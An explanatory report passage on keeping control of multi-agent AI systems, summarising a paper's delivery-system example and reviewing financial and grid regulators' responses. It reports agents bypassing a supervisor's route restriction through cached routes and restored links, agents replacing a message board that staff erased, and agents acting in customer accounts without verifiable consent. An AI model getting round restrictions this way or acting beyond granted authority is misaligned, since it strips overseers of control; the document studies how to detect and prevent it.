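Even a company with full authority over a multi-agent system can gradually lose control of it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery system in which agents plan routes, check them and send out vehicles. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Later, the checking agents keep approved routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries speed up, and the system appears to be working normally.

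The next time the supervisor withholds routes to a region, vehicles still go there because the dispatch agent gets an old route through a repaired link. Every agent has stayed within its role. The supervisor is still withholding its routes, but the delivery system no longer needs them to reach the region.

Han and Boyle judge a restriction by two numbers. One is the highest chance that the prohibited effect still occurs, given a stated set of ways in which agents might adapt. The other is how much useful service continues. A restriction J is acceptable if

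Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u,

where ε is the highest risk and u the lowest level of service that the supervisor accepts. The system counts as reversible as long as the supervisor has at least one acceptable restriction. The invented figures below use a risk limit of 1% and a service minimum of 90%.

| Restriction | Risk of delivery to the closed region | Other deliveries that continue | Acceptable? |
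|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before learning | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after learning | 40% | 95% | No |
| Require current permission at dispatch, after learning | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The permission check works because it controls the final step, whichever route the agents use. It is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, but hard to add beforehand. Agents may eventually find a way around it too.

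Han and Boyle therefore propose a handoff in which the operator tests the new restriction, gives the supervisor the right to use it, carries over any ban already in force, and only then retires the old restriction. A written record lists the assumptions behind each restriction and the changes that require a new test. A new communication link or a transfer of dispatch authority, for instance, would require retesting the permission check.

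Even if a restriction on agents works, people don't have good reason to rely on it without a record showing that it does. For example, if the operator fails to log a transfer of dispatch authority, the remaining records can't show whether the new holder can bypass the check. Asking the agents isn't enough, since they are the ones being restricted.

If a supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent can't tell the cut from a fault and may restore the link. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should propose new links while a separate process, which agents can't modify, approves them. This would slow recovery from genuine faults. They also suggest that a supervisor could apply a narrow emergency stop at once on thin evidence, but would need new evidence and independent approval to lift it.

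No experiment has tested the full proposal. Han and Boyle outline an experiment that would copy a group of agents, let the copies learn and delegate in different ways, and then impose the same restriction on each. Finding no difference between the copies would also be useful, because it would show that a simple permission check is enough.

Agents can get around restrictions, as they did at OpenAI when they replaced a message board that staff had erased. Operators should therefore test whether restrictions work instead of inferring it from agents' good behaviour. A bank that blocks its agents from paying a certain supplier could, for example, submit a harmless test invoice and check whether the agents can still pay it by any route.

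Rehearsals are much harder when agents span several organisations, because no administrator controls every copy or every channel. Han and Boyle do not settle which combination of partial restrictions would control the whole system.

### Warnings, recommendations and binding rules

Officials have warned about these risks more often than they have written rules for them.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
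|---|---|
| UK reporting of major incidents, extended to serious AI failures and near misses | Reporting rules exist; the regulator has confirmed the extension |
| Connection rules for large data centres on the US grid | Proposals before the federal regulator |
| The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for AI in finance | Recommendation |
| Customer consent for each action by an agent | Proposal by one Federal Reserve governor |
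| Market-wide kill switches for trading agents | Question under study |

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) offered a "menu" of AI practices that financial institutions "could apply", and in its press release it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the topics they cover, including board oversight, risk assessment, model selection and human oversight. These are mainly internal measures, so a firm could follow them well and still know little about how its agents interact with those of other firms.

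In her speech of 30 June, Breeden asks whether markets need market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presents this as a subject for research and doesn't announce a rule. Unless a kill switch could recognise AI trading, it would have to stop all trading.

Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that agents could move deposits as soon as they detect a better return or signs of trouble, causing bank runs that develop within minutes. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and couldn't verify that the customers had consented. Barr didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there were.

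He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for each specific action, technical limits on agents and rules that make them respect norms and values. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board. Authentication and consent would help most against impostors. Technical limits are more relevant to a run, because a fully authorised agent can still withdraw at the same moment as a million others.

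Barr's warning concerns harm that agents might do to banks in the future. He also said that firms don't yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many fear bank runs by agents.

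The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the UK financial system, gave a similar warning later that month. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined how agents at different institutions could amplify price swings and cash shortages when they respond to similar information.

Binding rules could extend beyond individual financial firms to their suppliers. The UK has a regime for regulating critical third parties, the outside companies that the financial system depends on. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had criticised the finance ministry for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies in the regime by the end of the year. Including them would help regulators address a failure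 at a common supplier, but it wouldn't by itself stop agents that are working properly from selling at the same time.

The grid proposals are similarly narrow. They could prevent another sudden loss of demand, but they don't cover whether an AI agent may switch a power line or which of its actions need approval.

Legal 500 reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority will extend its existing incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. The regulator isn't currently seeking new powers over AI. Firms will have to spend time reporting events that caused no loss, and may disagree about what counts as a near miss. But the regulator could notice when several firms' agents make the same mistake in the same week, which no firm could learn from its own records.
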